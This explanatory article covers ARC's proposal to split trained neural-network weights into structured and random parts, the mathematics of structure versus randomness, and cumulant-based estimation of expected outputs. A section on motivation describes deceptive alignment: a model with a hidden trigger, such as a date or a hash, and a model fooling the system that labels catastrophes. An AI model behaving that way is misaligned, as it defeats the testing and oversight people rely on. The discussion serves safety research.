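# Structure and randomness in the weights of partially trained neural networks

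## The problem and the proposed split

The weights of a neural network are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Before training, they are drawn independently at random from a simple distribution, and mathematicians can predict a good deal about how a large network with such weights behaves. Training shifts the weights towards values that do well on some task. The predictions are then no longer guaranteed to hold, because the weights are no longer independent random draws. In May 2026, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, suggested treating the weights of a partially trained network as a structured component, which training has selected, together with a random component. The idea has a long record in pure mathematics, but for neural networks it is so far only a suggestion a few sentences long.

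### Networks, weights and training

The networks in question are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, among the plainest kinds of neural network. An MLP takes in a list of *n* numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer first multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, so that every new number is a weighted sum of all the old ones. It then applies a fixed function φ, the activation function, to each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each position in a layer is a neuron, and the number of neurons in a layer, *n*, is the width. With *L* such layers (the hidden layers) and a last matrix to produce the output, the whole function is

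$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)}\cdots\phi(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big),$$

where θ stands for all the weight matrices together. This is the definition that Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use in the paper that contains the proposal. Their main experiments have four hidden layers of width 256, which makes five matrices of 65,536 entries each, or about 328,000 weights.

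Random initialisation means drawing every weight independently from a fixed distribution, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*, where *n* is the network's width. The variance decreases as the width grows because each neuron sums *n* terms, and the factor of 2 compensates for ReLU setting negative values to zero. This keeps the typical size of the outputs around 1 at any width.

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. The algorithm measures the loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad, computes which direction to move each weight to lower it, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats. In practice, the loss at each step is computed on a small random batch of inputs, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent. After the first step, every weight has moved by an amount that depends on the data and the other weights,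 and the network counts as partially trained from then on.

### An average over inputs

The task behind the proposal is easy to state. Given the weights θ of one particular network, estimate

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal N(0,I_n)}\big[M_\theta(X)\big],$$

the average output when the *n* input numbers are independent standard Gaussian draws. This is the expected output, and it covers more than the name suggests. If one applies a loss function to the output, the same expression gives the expected loss. If one applies a function that equals 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, it gives the probability of the event.

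Most theory of random networks holds the input fixed and averages over the choice of weights, so its results describe the whole population of random networks. Statistical physicists call this an annealed average, and they call the average over inputs for fixed weights a quenched average.

A network with one hidden layer and a single output shows how far apart the two can be. Write its output as $\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x)$, where $w_j$ is the list of weights going into neuron *j* and $v_j$ is the weight coming out of it. Fix any input and average over the weights: the answer is zero, because each $v_j$ is as likely to be positive as negative. Now fix the weights and average over inputs. The sum $w_j\cdot x$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $|w_j|$, and the ReLU of such a number averages $|w_j|/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the expected output is exactly

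$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_j v_j\,|w_j|.$$

For a wide network at initialisation, this quantity typically has a magnitude of about 0.8, positive for some networks and negative for others. The annealed average of zero is correct, but it does not describe the particular network being studied.

The formula is also a small mechanistic estimate because it gives the answer from the weights alone, with no input run through the network. It holds for trained weights too, since Gaussian inputs make $w_j\cdot x$ Gaussian whatever the weights are. A second hidden layer requires approximation because its inputs have passed through a ReLU and are no longer Gaussian. Wu and colleagues can guarantee the accuracy of their approximations only for random weights.

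### Sampling and its limit

The standard way to estimate an expected output is to run the network on *N* independent random inputs and average the results. If a single output has variance σ², the average has an expected squared error of σ²/*N*. Ten thousand runs give an error of about 1% of a standard deviation, and each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many runs. Sampling is a strong default because none of this depends on what the network is like inside. Reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs, and each run takes on the order of *n*² multiplications per layer, so the total is on the order of *n*²/ε².

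Wu and colleagues improve on sampling for random networks. Their method, cumulant propagation, carries summary statistics of the neurons' values from layer to layer. For a fixed depth and a small enough error, it needs only about *n*/ε² operations. At width 256 with four hidden layers, it sometimes used less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same accuracy. It often took longer to run, however, because nobody had optimised the code, according to the Alignment Research Center's companion post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

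The gap matters most for rare events. The chance of never seeing an event of probability *p* in *N* runs is about $e^{-Np}$, so at *p* = 1/(100*N*) sampling returns an estimate of zero 99 times out of 100. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that an estimate of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. (This is Gabriel Wu, not Wilson Wu of the 2026 paper.) When *p* < 1/*N*, sampling has a larger expected squared error (about *p*/*N*) than always guessing zero (*p*²).

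Wu and colleagues tested this on random networks by estimating the probability that a neuron's value exceeds 3. Using as much compute as 5,695 sampling runs, their method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N*. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/*N*.

*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center that sets out the research programme, gives a simple example of how to estimate the probability of an event that never occurs in the sample. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of the catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while sampling the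 conditions one at a time takes about three million. This reduction depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they tend to occur together, the estimate could be too low by a factor of up to a trillion.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the same post gives an example that makes the idea fairly clear. Suppose a network outputs only 0 or 1, and there is reason to expect its average over all 2ⁿ possible inputs to be about zero. An estimator then checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator reports 100/2ⁿ, because it has checked only those hundred inputs and has found nothing in the network's structure to suggest that the others should resemble them.

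### Why a safety organisation wants this

Wu and Hilton worry that a failure that occurs once in a billion test inputs can become far more common when the inputs change, especially if somebody chooses them to cause trouble, as with the "jailbreak" prompts that get language models to break their rules. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, behaves perfectly if it is not, and does something else entirely if it is. This is a case of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing and differently later on. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles to imitate 2032, but a capable model might spot the inconsistencies. A cryptographic trigger would be harder to test for. It could be an input that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros, and there may be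 no quick way to find one. Running the model will not expose either trigger, but in both cases the weights contain the branch that leads to the bad behaviour.

Ordinary training has the same weakness, because stochastic gradient descent gets no signal to avoid a dangerous event that never appears in the batches. ARC would like to run gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate of the loss instead, an approach Wu and colleagues call mechanistic training. The estimate would have to stay accurate as the weights change, but a guarantee for random weights doesn't cover weights that training has changed.

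Somebody in Hilton's audience asked why the probability of a catastrophe on an ordinary set of inputs should be informative about inputs chosen by an adversary. Hilton replied that one can randomise the details one cannot fake, such as the name of the president in 2032, until at least some of the inputs would convince the model. That seems a partial answer at best, since somebody still has to think of the right family of inputs. *Competing with sampling* concedes that a model cleverer than the system that labels outputs as catastrophic might learn to fool that system.

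The evidence from trained networks is also less encouraging than that from random ones. Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on small trained language models of one, two and four layers, using outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowing each method 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for having searched, gave the best results. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values came second, ahead of plain sampling. These extrapolation methods used only the last stage of the network, so the result is weak evidence against a full mechanistic analysis. Still, a mechanistic analysis would have to outperform the search-based methods, at least where a search can succeed.

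Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2026 paper who has since returned to ARC as its executive director, puts the chance of ARC achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he argues that the work is worth pursuing at those odds because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

### The proposal

In their discussion of mechanistic training, Wu and colleagues say that their method would not work for the whole of training. They suggest that adapting it may require something like Terence Tao's dichotomy between structure and randomness, in which mathematicians divide an object into a part they can describe and a part that behaves like noise. The weights would have "a structured component that has been selected to give the model low loss" and a random component. Under open problems, they add that identifying the structure in a learned network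 will probably require access to the training trajectory, the record of how the weights changed during training. They leave the elaboration to future work, and they do not define either component, give an algorithm for the split, or report an experiment on it.

Later publications have not filled the gap. By late September 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had listed three further posts: one on estimation problems built from random products, one announcing a contest on random MLPs, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a survey of the research programme by Michael Winer, who also co-wrote the paper. The survey discusses structure in trained weights, but Winer calls many of the thoughts in this area half-baked, which he attributes to ARC not fully understanding even one non-trivial problem of this type.

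Short as it is, the suggestion makes three claims, and they could fail separately.

Any weight matrix *W* can be written as *W* = *S* + (*W* − *S*), for any choice of *S*. Setting *S* = *W* counts everything as structure and explains nothing, while setting *S* = 0 ignores the effects of training. The split is therefore meaningful only if the structured component is much simpler than the full set of weights and the remainder is something one can calculate with. The split also doesn't have to be a sum. The Alignment Research Center's companion post describes a possible split in which the structured component is a probability distribution, and the actual weights look like an ordinary random draw from it.

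To say that the structured component was selected for low loss is a claim about its history, and selection need not leave anything that a short description can capture. *Competing with sampling* describes a training procedure that tries random settings of the weights until it finds one whose average output is exceptionally high. Every weight in the chosen network still comes from a random draw. An estimator that ignores the selection will give wrong answers, yet there may be nothing to say about the network except that it was selected. The 2026 wording uses "structured" and "selected" together as if they always coincided.

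The proposal assumes that whatever remains after the structure is taken out can be treated as random. It depends mostly on this assumption, because the theorems of Wu and colleagues are averages over independent Gaussian weights. But the remainder has been through the same training as the structure, and the two may well depend on each other. The remainder does not need to be truly random, as long as the estimate is about as accurate as it would be with a random remainder. One can check this by sampling for common events, but the check takes a great deal of computation for the rare events that motivate the work. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each of their small models on 2³² inputs, about four billion.

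This raises three questions. What does it mean to call one part of the weights structured and the rest random? Which of the many possible splits leave a remainder that we can safely treat as random? How can we find such a split, either from the finished weights or from a record of their training?

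## Structure and randomness in mathematics

Mathematicians often need to prove that something holds for every large object of some kind, when the objects range from perfectly regular to completely irregular. An argument that works at one end of the range usually fails at the other. The dichotomy between structure and randomness is a way to combine an argument for each end. *The dichotomy between structure and randomness, arithmetic progressions, and the primes*, Tao's paper for the 2006 International Congress of Mathematicians, explains it through Szemerédi's theorem of 1975. The theorem states that any set of whole numbers with positive density contains arithmetic progressions of every length. An arithmetic progression is an evenly spaced run of whole numbers, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, and positive density means roughly that the set fills at least some fixed fraction of the number line.

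Suppose each whole number is included in a set independently with probability δ. A given arithmetic progression of length *k* then lies in the set with probability $\delta^k$, and since there are infinitely many such progressions, some of them lie in the set. The set of numbers *n* for which the fractional part of $n\sqrt2$ is below 0.1 involves no chance, but it also contains long progressions, for a different reason. Since $169\sqrt2$ is about 239.002, adding 169 to *n* usually raises the fractional part of $n\sqrt2$ by only about 0.002, so the progression 0, 169, 338 and so on stays in the set for 48 terms.

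An arbitrary set may be structured, random, or a mixture of the two, such as a random selection from a structured set. Szemerédi's theorem has several proofs, which use combinatorics, ergodic theory, Fourier analysis and hypergraphs. According to Tao, each proof shows, in the terms of its own field, that a dense set is or contains a random-looking part of a structured set, and then applies the arguments for both structured and random sets.

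### Defining the two parts

*Structure and randomness in combinatorics* (Tao, 2007), a tutorial for computer scientists, gives a general version. The objects are vectors with an inner product ⟨*f*, *g*⟩, which measures how strongly *f* and *g* correlate. For functions on a finite set, the inner product is the average of *f*(*x*)*g*(*x*) over the set. The squared length ‖*f*‖² = ⟨*f*, *f*⟩ is the energy of *f*. One then chooses a collection *S* of basic structured objects, each of length at most 1, and the remaining definitions and results depend on that choice.

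An object is structured if it is a combination $c_1v_1+\dots+c_Mv_M$ of a small number *M* of members of *S*, with coefficients that are not too large. It is ε-pseudorandom if

$$|\langle f,v\rangle|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } v \text{ in } S.$$

The members of *S* also serve as tests, and an object is pseudorandom if it correlates with none of them by more than ε. This definition does not involve chance, so a completely determined object can be pseudorandom, depending on *S*.

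For example, take strings of 100 bits, and let *f* be +1 if the number of pairs of ones in the string is even and −1 if it is odd. Let *S* contain all the parity functions, each of which depends only on whether the number of ones in some fixed subset of the bits is even or odd. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of these, and *f* correlates with each of them by less than 10⁻¹⁵, so it is almost perfectly random by this standard. If *S* also contains the functions that depend on products of two bits, *f* belongs to *S* and is perfectly structured.

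The aim is to write any object as

$$f=f_{\text{str}}+f_{\text{psd}}+f_{\text{err}},$$

with a structured part, a pseudorandom part and an error of small length. If the members of *S* span the whole space, as they usually do, one can always put all of *f* into the structured part. To be of any use, a theorem has to limit the number of pieces there.

### The energy argument

The basic theorem has a short proof. Assume that *f* has energy at most 1, and start with the remainder *r* equal to *f* and an empty structured part. If *r* is ε-pseudorandom, stop. Otherwise some *v* in *S* correlates with *r* by more than ε. Subtract from *r* the part that lies along *v*, which is *cv* with *c* = ⟨*r*, *v*⟩/‖*v*‖², and add it to the structured part. By Pythagoras's theorem,

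$$\|r-cv\|^2=\|r\|^2-\frac{\langle r,v\rangle^2}{\|v\|^2}\le\|r\|^2-\varepsilon^2,$$

where the last step uses the fact that *v* has length at most 1. Then test the new remainder in the same way. Its energy started at 1 or less, falls by at least ε² each time, and cannot go below zero, so the process stops after at most 1/ε² steps.

Refitting all the coefficients after each step keeps the structured part at right angles to the remainder, so the structured part gains exactly the energy that the remainder loses. This gain is at least ε² per step, which is why mathematicians call this an energy increment argument.

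For ε = 0.1, a hundred pieces are enough, whether the object has a thousand coordinates or a trillion. The proof requires only that *v* exist and gives no method for finding it. Searching through *S* may be impractically slow.

A hundred pieces is also a lot of structure when the remainder can still correlate with a test by 0.1. Tao considers this version not very useful in applications, because the remainder can easily have a larger effect than the fine detail of the structured part. The strong version limits the remainder's correlations much more tightly. For any function *F* chosen in advance, however fast it grows, the theorem gives a structured part with at most *M* pieces, a remainder that correlates with no test by more than 1/*F*(*M*), and an error of length at most ε. The number *M* depends on *F* and ε but not on the size of the object.

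The proof runs the basic process in stages, using *F* to set a far stricter threshold at each stage than at the one before. All the stages together can remove at most 1 unit of energy, so at least one of the first 1/ε² + 1 stages removes no more than ε². The structured part is everything removed before that stage, the error is what that stage removes, and the pseudorandom part is what remains afterwards.

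However, *M* can be very large, because it comes from applying *F* about 1/ε² times in a row. If *F*(*M*) = 2^*M*, for example, applying *F* five times, starting from 1, gives 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with almost 20,000 digits. Timothy Gowers proved that bounds of this kind are unavoidable in the best-known application, to graphs.

### A graph in two halves

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. For example, a random graph might have 1,000 vertices in two halves of 500, with each pair joined independently, with probability 0.7 if both vertices are in the same half and 0.3 if they are not. About half of all pairs end up joined. In a uniform random graph with the same number of edges, three vertices form a triangle with probability about 0.5³ = 0.125.

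To get the answer for the two-block graph, give each vertex *x* a sign *s*(*x*), +1 in one half and −1 in the other. The probability of an edge between *x* and *y* is then 0.5 + 0.2 *s*(*x*)*s*(*y*), and the triangle density is the average of

$$\big(0.5+0.2\,s(x)s(y)\big)\big(0.5+0.2\,s(y)s(z)\big)\big(0.5+0.2\,s(z)s(x)\big).$$

Multiplying out gives 0.5³, plus 0.2³ from the term in which every sign appears twice and cancels. Every other term contains a sign that appears only once, so it averages to zero. The triangle density is therefore 0.125 + 0.008 = 0.133. This gives about 22.1 million triangles, compared with 20.8 million in the uniform graph, and random variation changes either count by only about 0.1 million.

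This calculation used only the block structure and ignored the outcomes of half a million coin tosses. If we write the graph as a table *f* with a 1 for each edge and a 0 for each missing edge, the energy of *f* is 0.5, of which the block pattern accounts for 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The other 0.21, or 42% of the total, comes from the part the calculation left out, the remainder *r*, which is the difference between the actual edges and their probabilities. This remainder has almost no effect on the number of triangles because its positive and negative entries cancel in the average.

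Tao's congress paper gives an inequality that makes this precise for any remainder, including one that chance did not produce. Define the size of *r* by

$$\|r\|_{\square}^4=\text{the average of } r(x,y)\,r(x,y')\,r(x',y)\,r(x',y')$$

over all choices of *x*, *x*′, *y* and *y*′. If three tables have entries between −1 and 1, the triangle average of the three is no larger than the size of any one of them. Replacing the graph by its block pattern, one edge of the triangle at a time, therefore changes the triangle density by at most 3‖*r*‖. Tao also shows that if this size is large, *r* must correlate with a rectangle, a table that is 1 when *x* is in some set *A* and *y* is in some set *B*, and 0 elsewhere. So rectangles are the right tests for counting triangles.

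This bound is usually far larger than the actual error, though. For the graph of 1,000 vertices, ‖*r*‖ is about 0.1, so the inequality allows an error of 0.3, more than twice the triangle density. The actual error is typically below 0.001. The gap is so large because the inequality must hold even for the remainder of that size that causes the most error, and a random remainder causes far less.

### The regularity lemmas

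In the example the two halves were known in advance. Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which he developed to prove his theorem on progressions, states that every large graph has an approximate description of the same kind. One can divide the vertices into *m* equal parts, with a small leftover set, so that all but at most ε*m*² of the pairs of parts are ε-regular. Two parts *A* and *B* with edge density *d* are ε-regular if the edges between them are spread evenly, meaning that for any subsets *A*′ and *B*′ that contain at least a fraction ε of their parts, the number of edges between them is within ε|*A*′||*B*′| of *d*|*A*′||*B*′|. The number of parts needed depends on ε and not on the size of the graph, but it is one of the enormous numbers that the strong theorem produces.

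Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan found a weaker version of the regularity lemma with a simpler structured part. Their approximation only has to give the number of edges between any two sets of vertices to within ε*N*², where *N* is the number of vertices. Tao points out that the basic energy argument gives almost exactly this when *S* is the collection of rectangles. The structured part is a sum of about 1/ε² cut matrices, each constant on one rectangle and zero elsewhere.

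For a graph with 10,000 vertices, a full list of which pairs are joined takes about 50 million bits. With ε = 0.1, the approximation needs about 100 cut matrices. Each requires two sets of vertices, which take 20,000 bits, and a coefficient, so the description takes about 2 million bits. Describing the approximation as a partition of the vertices takes much more space, because the 100 cut matrices use 200 sets of vertices, and the overlaps between 200 sets can create up to 2²⁰⁰ parts.

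The weak theorem is enough to estimate the overall triangle density of a large graph to within a fixed error, but not to prove the triangle removal lemma. The lemma states that if a graph has very few triangles, deleting a small fraction of its edges can remove them all. The proof divides the vertices into as many as $2^T$ parts and deletes the edges between pairs of parts that are sparse or irregular. If a triangle survives, its three vertices lie in parts with many edges between them, and the structured component predicts many more triangles there. But three parts out of $2^T$ are a tiny portion of the graph. If δ is the fraction of edges we may delete, the predicted triangle density is only about $\delta^6/2^{3T}$, and the contribution of the remainder has to be smaller still. The proof therefore needs the strong theorem, which lets us choose *F*, and *F* has to grow exponentially here.

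Tao remarks that one could also prove the strong theorem for graphs by treating the graph as a matrix and using its singular values. Researchers also examine singular values when they look for structure in trained weight matrices.

### The primes

In the best-known use of the dichotomy, Ben Green and Terence Tao proved that the prime numbers contain arithmetic progressions of every length. Only about one number in ln *N* is prime near *N*, so the primes have density zero and Szemerédi's theorem does not apply to them directly.

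Green and Tao first remove the obvious structure in the primes. For example, almost all primes are odd. To remove this bias, one can study the numbers *n* for which 2*n* + 1 is prime, which begin 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and are not biased towards odd numbers. A progression among these gives a progression among the primes. Replacing 2 by the product of all small primes removes the corresponding patterns for 3, 5, 7 and so on.

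The energy argument still fails at this stage. Because primes are scarce, one gives each prime near *N* a weight of about ln *N*, so that the average over all numbers is 1. But the average of the squares is then about ln *N*, which grows without limit. The energy therefore no longer starts at 1 or less, and the process may not stop after a fixed number of steps.

Green and Tao avoided this problem by using the almost primes, a larger set of numbers that have few or no small factors. The primes make up a positive fraction of this set, and number theorists understand it well enough to prove that it is pseudorandom. With suitable weights, the almost primes have an average close to 1 on essentially every structured set of numbers. Since the primes lie among them, the average of the primes on a structured set can exceed this by at most about a constant factor. The structured part of the primes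 consists of such averages, so it is bounded, and so is its energy.

The result is a dense model of the primes, a bounded function with a positive average that no test in the class can distinguish from the weighted primes. Szemerédi's theorem guarantees arithmetic progressions in the model, and an inequality like the one for triangles shows that the pseudorandom part cannot cancel them.

*Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2008) states the principle without reference to primes. If *D* is a dense subset of a pseudorandom set, then some set that is dense in the whole domain is indistinguishable from *D*. The proof works for almost any family of tests for telling sets apart.

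The right family depends on the length of the progressions. For three terms, it is enough to test for correlation with ordinary waves, which repeat at a fixed rate. For four terms it is not. Tao gives the example of a wave on *N* points whose phase grows in proportion to *x*² rather than *x*. It has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt N$ with any ordinary wave, so it passes every test in the first family. But for any *x* and any step *d*,

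$$x^2-3(x+d)^2+3(x+2d)^2-(x+3d)^2=0,$$

so the phases at the four terms of every progression are exactly related. A remainder with this pattern can change the number of four-term progressions a great deal. To count those, one has to add quadratic waves and some more complicated relatives to the tests, and whatever correlates with them moves into the structured part.

### Tests with limited computing power

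In his 2007 tutorial, Tao noted that definitions of structure and randomness based on computation seemed to fit the same framework, but that all the applications so far had used simpler ones. A year later, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan circulated a theorem that covers both. In the published version of 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, start with any function *g* that takes values between 0 and 1 on a finite set, and any family of tests *f* with values in the same range. They prove that there is a function *h*, also between 0 and 1 and with the same average as *g*, such that

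$$\big|\mathbb E[g(x)f(x)]-\mathbb E[h(x)f(x)]\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every test } f,$$

and *h* is simple relative to the tests. One can build it from a number of tests that is polynomial in 1/ε, using only sums, products, multiplication by constants and yes-or-no thresholds. If the tests are all the functions that small circuits can compute, a somewhat larger circuit can compute *h*. In the earlier notation, *h* is the structured part and *g* − *h* the pseudorandom part.

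The simulator *h* can be a poor approximation of *g*. If coin tosses set each value of *g* to 0 or 1, the constant function *h* = ½ is a valid simulator even though it is off by ½ at every point, because no small circuit can predict in which direction it is off.

One of the two proofs resembles boosting, a machine learning method that builds an accurate predictor out of many poor ones. Each round of boosting finds a simple rule that does slightly better than chance where the current predictor goes wrong, and adds a little of that rule to the predictor. A simple version of the proof starts with a constant *h*. Whenever some test *f* correlates with *g* − *h* by more than ε, the proof adds ε*f* to *h*, or subtracts ε*f* if the correlation is negative, and then cuts off any values outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding or subtracting ε*f* reduces the average of (*g* − *h*)² by at least 2ε² −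 ε² = ε², and cutting off values can only bring *h* closer to *g*. After at most 1/ε² rounds, no such test remains. This is the energy argument again, with the extra condition that *h* must stay in the same range as *g*.

Trevisan and colleagues trace the link with boosting to Russell Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma. The lemma concerns yes-or-no functions that every small circuit gets wrong on at least some fixed fraction of inputs. For any such function, there is a sizeable set of inputs on which no small circuit does much better than guessing. Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio had shown that any boosting algorithm yields a proof of this lemma. The 2009 theorem also implies the hardcore lemma, the Frieze–Kannan lemma and the dense model theorem.

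The simulator *h* generally has to be more complex than the tests it fools. For any circuit size *s*, there are functions *g* that hardly correlate with anything a circuit of size *s* can compute, although a moderately larger circuit can compute *g* exactly. If *h* has size *s*, the larger circuit can distinguish *g* from *h* by using *g* itself as the test, since *g* correlates perfectly with itself and hardly at all with *h*. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) partly avoids this requirement by letting the size limit on the tests vary with *g*, below a fixed ceiling. Its simulators fool tests that are polynomially larger than the simulators, provided that ε is constant.

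Researchers on fairness in machine learning independently arrived at the same condition, which they call multiaccuracy. It requires a predictor to be right on average for each group in some collection. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that multiaccuracy is equivalent to the 2009 condition, and study a stronger condition called multicalibration. A multicalibrated predictor must also be right on average among the members of each group who receive the same prediction. In terms of the split, the remainder must average out even among points where the structured part has the same value. Multiaccuracy allows the remainder to depend on the structured part in ways that the original tests do not detect.

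### What to choose before splitting weights

Anyone applying one of these theorems to a weight matrix must first choose a class of structured objects, a family of tests and an acceptable error.

The structured class has to include the patterns that training produces, or those patterns will end up in the remainder. It also should not depend on how the neurons are numbered, because renumbering the neurons of a hidden layer, together with their weights, does not change what the network computes. Rectangles satisfy this condition, since a set of neurons remains a set under any numbering. So do low-rank matrices, which are sums of a few products of a column and a row. Ordinary waves do not, because they depend on the order of the entries.

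Tao describes two ways to choose the tests. The first is to fix the structured objects and use them as the tests, as in the energy argument. The second is to start with what the remainder must not affect and then try to work out what kind of structure is left, which tends to be the harder part. The second approach seems to suit networks better, because there is a definite quantity to estimate, the expected output.

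Weights differ from graphs in one important way here. The triangle count uses each edge of a triangle once, so the remainder averages out and one can drop it. The expected output of a network with one hidden layer depends on the lengths of the weight lists $w_j$. If $w_j=s_j+r_j$, where $s_j$ is structured and $r_j$ is the remainder, then

$$|w_j|^2=|s_j|^2+2\,s_j\cdot r_j+|r_j|^2.$$

The last term is never negative, so it does not average out. At random initialisation, the structured part is zero, and dropping the remainder would leave a network that always outputs zero. So besides having small correlations with fixed tests, the remainder must have squares that behave like those of a random draw from a stated distribution, and the middle term must be about as small as it would be if the remainder were independent of the structure. The requirement on the middle term resembles multicalibration.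 There are more such requirements for deeper networks, as there are for longer progressions. Even if the remainder met them all and had small correlations with every efficient test, it could still contain structure that no efficient test can detect.

The acceptable error for networks is much smaller than in most of these theorems. Wu and colleagues' result, which outperforms sampling by a factor of the width *n*, applies to typical errors of about 1/*n* or less. If the error in the output were about as large as the remaining correlation ε, one would need ε = 1/*n*, and the basic theorem would allow up to *n*² structured pieces. At width 256, that is 65,536 pieces for a matrix with 65,536 entries, so the theorem guarantees no simplification. Rare events make the problem worse because an error of ε can hide anything with a probability well below ε, which is also why triangle removal needs the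 strong theorem. The general theorems hold for every matrix, including the least favourable ones. For a split of trained weights to be useful, the weights would need to have far less structure than these theorems allow for, and the remainder would need to be much closer to random than small correlations can guarantee.

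## Why random weights make a network predictable

Estimating a network's average output from its weights alone requires describing how the neurons' values vary together as the input varies. For an arbitrary network, this description could be far too complicated to work with. But in a wide network with random weights, the values entering each layer of activation functions are close to jointly Gaussian, so their means and covariances determine nearly everything else about them. The departures from a Gaussian shrink at known rates as the width grows. Cumulant propagation, Wu and colleagues' method, calculates the largest departures and ignores the rest.

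### Cumulants

Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution in increasing detail. For a single variable *X*, the first cumulant is the mean μ and the second is the variance σ². The third is the average of (*X* − μ)³, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The fourth is the average of (*X* − μ)⁴ minus 3σ⁴, which compares the tails with those of a Gaussian. A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero from the third onwards. The first four cumulants of a fair coin toss that gives +1 or −1 are 0, 1, 0 and −2.

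Several variables together have joint cumulants, and κ[*X*, *Y*] is simply the covariance. The joint cumulants of three variables satisfy

$$\mathbb E[XYZ]=\kappa[X,Y,Z]+\kappa[X,Y]\kappa[Z]+\kappa[X,Z]\kappa[Y]+\kappa[Y,Z]\kappa[X]+\kappa[X]\kappa[Y]\kappa[Z],$$

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into groups, and the same rule defines the higher orders. For example, let *X* and *Y* be independent tosses of ±1, and let *Z* = *XY*. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. But *XYZ* is always 1, so κ[*X*, *Y*, *Z*] = 1. The third-order cumulant picks up a dependence that no pair of variables reveals.

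Cumulants suit neural networks because they are easy to calculate for weighted sums. They are linear in each argument, so κ[*aX* + *bY*, *Z*] = *a*κ[*X*, *Z*] + *b*κ[*Y*, *Z*], and any cumulant that mixes independent variables is zero. If we add *n* independent coin tosses, each ±1, and divide by √*n*, the variance stays at 1, while the fourth cumulant is *n* × (−2)/*n*² = −2/*n*, or about −0.008 at *n* = 256. This illustrates the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent terms is nearly Gaussian.

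### Hermite expansions

Activation functions are not linear, so the rule for weighted sums does not apply to them. Wu and colleagues approximate them with Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, *z*, *z*² − 1, *z*³ − 3*z*. If *z* is a standard Gaussian variable, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. One can therefore find the coefficient of each polynomial separately, by averaging its product with the activation function. For ReLU, this gives

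$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\approx 0.399+0.5\,z+0.199\,(z^2-1)-0.017\,(z^4-6z^2+3)+\cdots$$

The cubic term is zero. The constant term, 1/√(2π), is the average of ReLU(*z*), and the terms up to *z*² account for about 98% of the average of its square. Stopping the series at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error. For a neuron with a different mean and variance, the algorithm shifts and rescales the polynomials and recalculates the coefficients.

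### From layer to layer

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order *K*. The inputs to the network are independent standard Gaussians, so their variances are 1 and all their other cumulants are zero.

When the network multiplies by a weight matrix, each new cumulant is a weighted sum of old ones. For covariances,

$$\kappa[Z_i,Z_j]=\sum_{a,b}W_{ia}W_{jb}\,\kappa[X_a,X_b],$$

and a cumulant of order *k* uses *k* copies of the weight matrix. This step adds no error of its own.

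At the activation functions, the algorithm puts the Hermite expansion in place of each function and multiplies out. If two neurons have Gaussian values with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, most of the terms average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_i),\mathrm{ReLU}(Z_j)]=\frac{\rho}{4}+\frac{\rho^2}{4\pi}+\frac{\rho^4}{48\pi}+\cdots$$

When the values are not quite Gaussian, the higher cumulants add corrections. For instance, the average of ReLU(*Z*) changes from 0.399 to approximately 0.399 − 0.017κ₄, where κ₄ is the fourth cumulant of *Z*. Wu and colleagues give a formula for every order as a sum over diagrams, and the algorithm keeps only part of that sum. After the last weight matrix, the algorithm uses the first-order cumulants as its estimate of the expected output.

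With *K* = 2, the algorithm treats every layer as Gaussian. Higher orders are more accurate but need much more storage. At width 256, the covariance matrix has 65,536 entries, the table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million, and the table of fourth-order cumulants has over 4 billion, although many of these entries are equal by symmetry.

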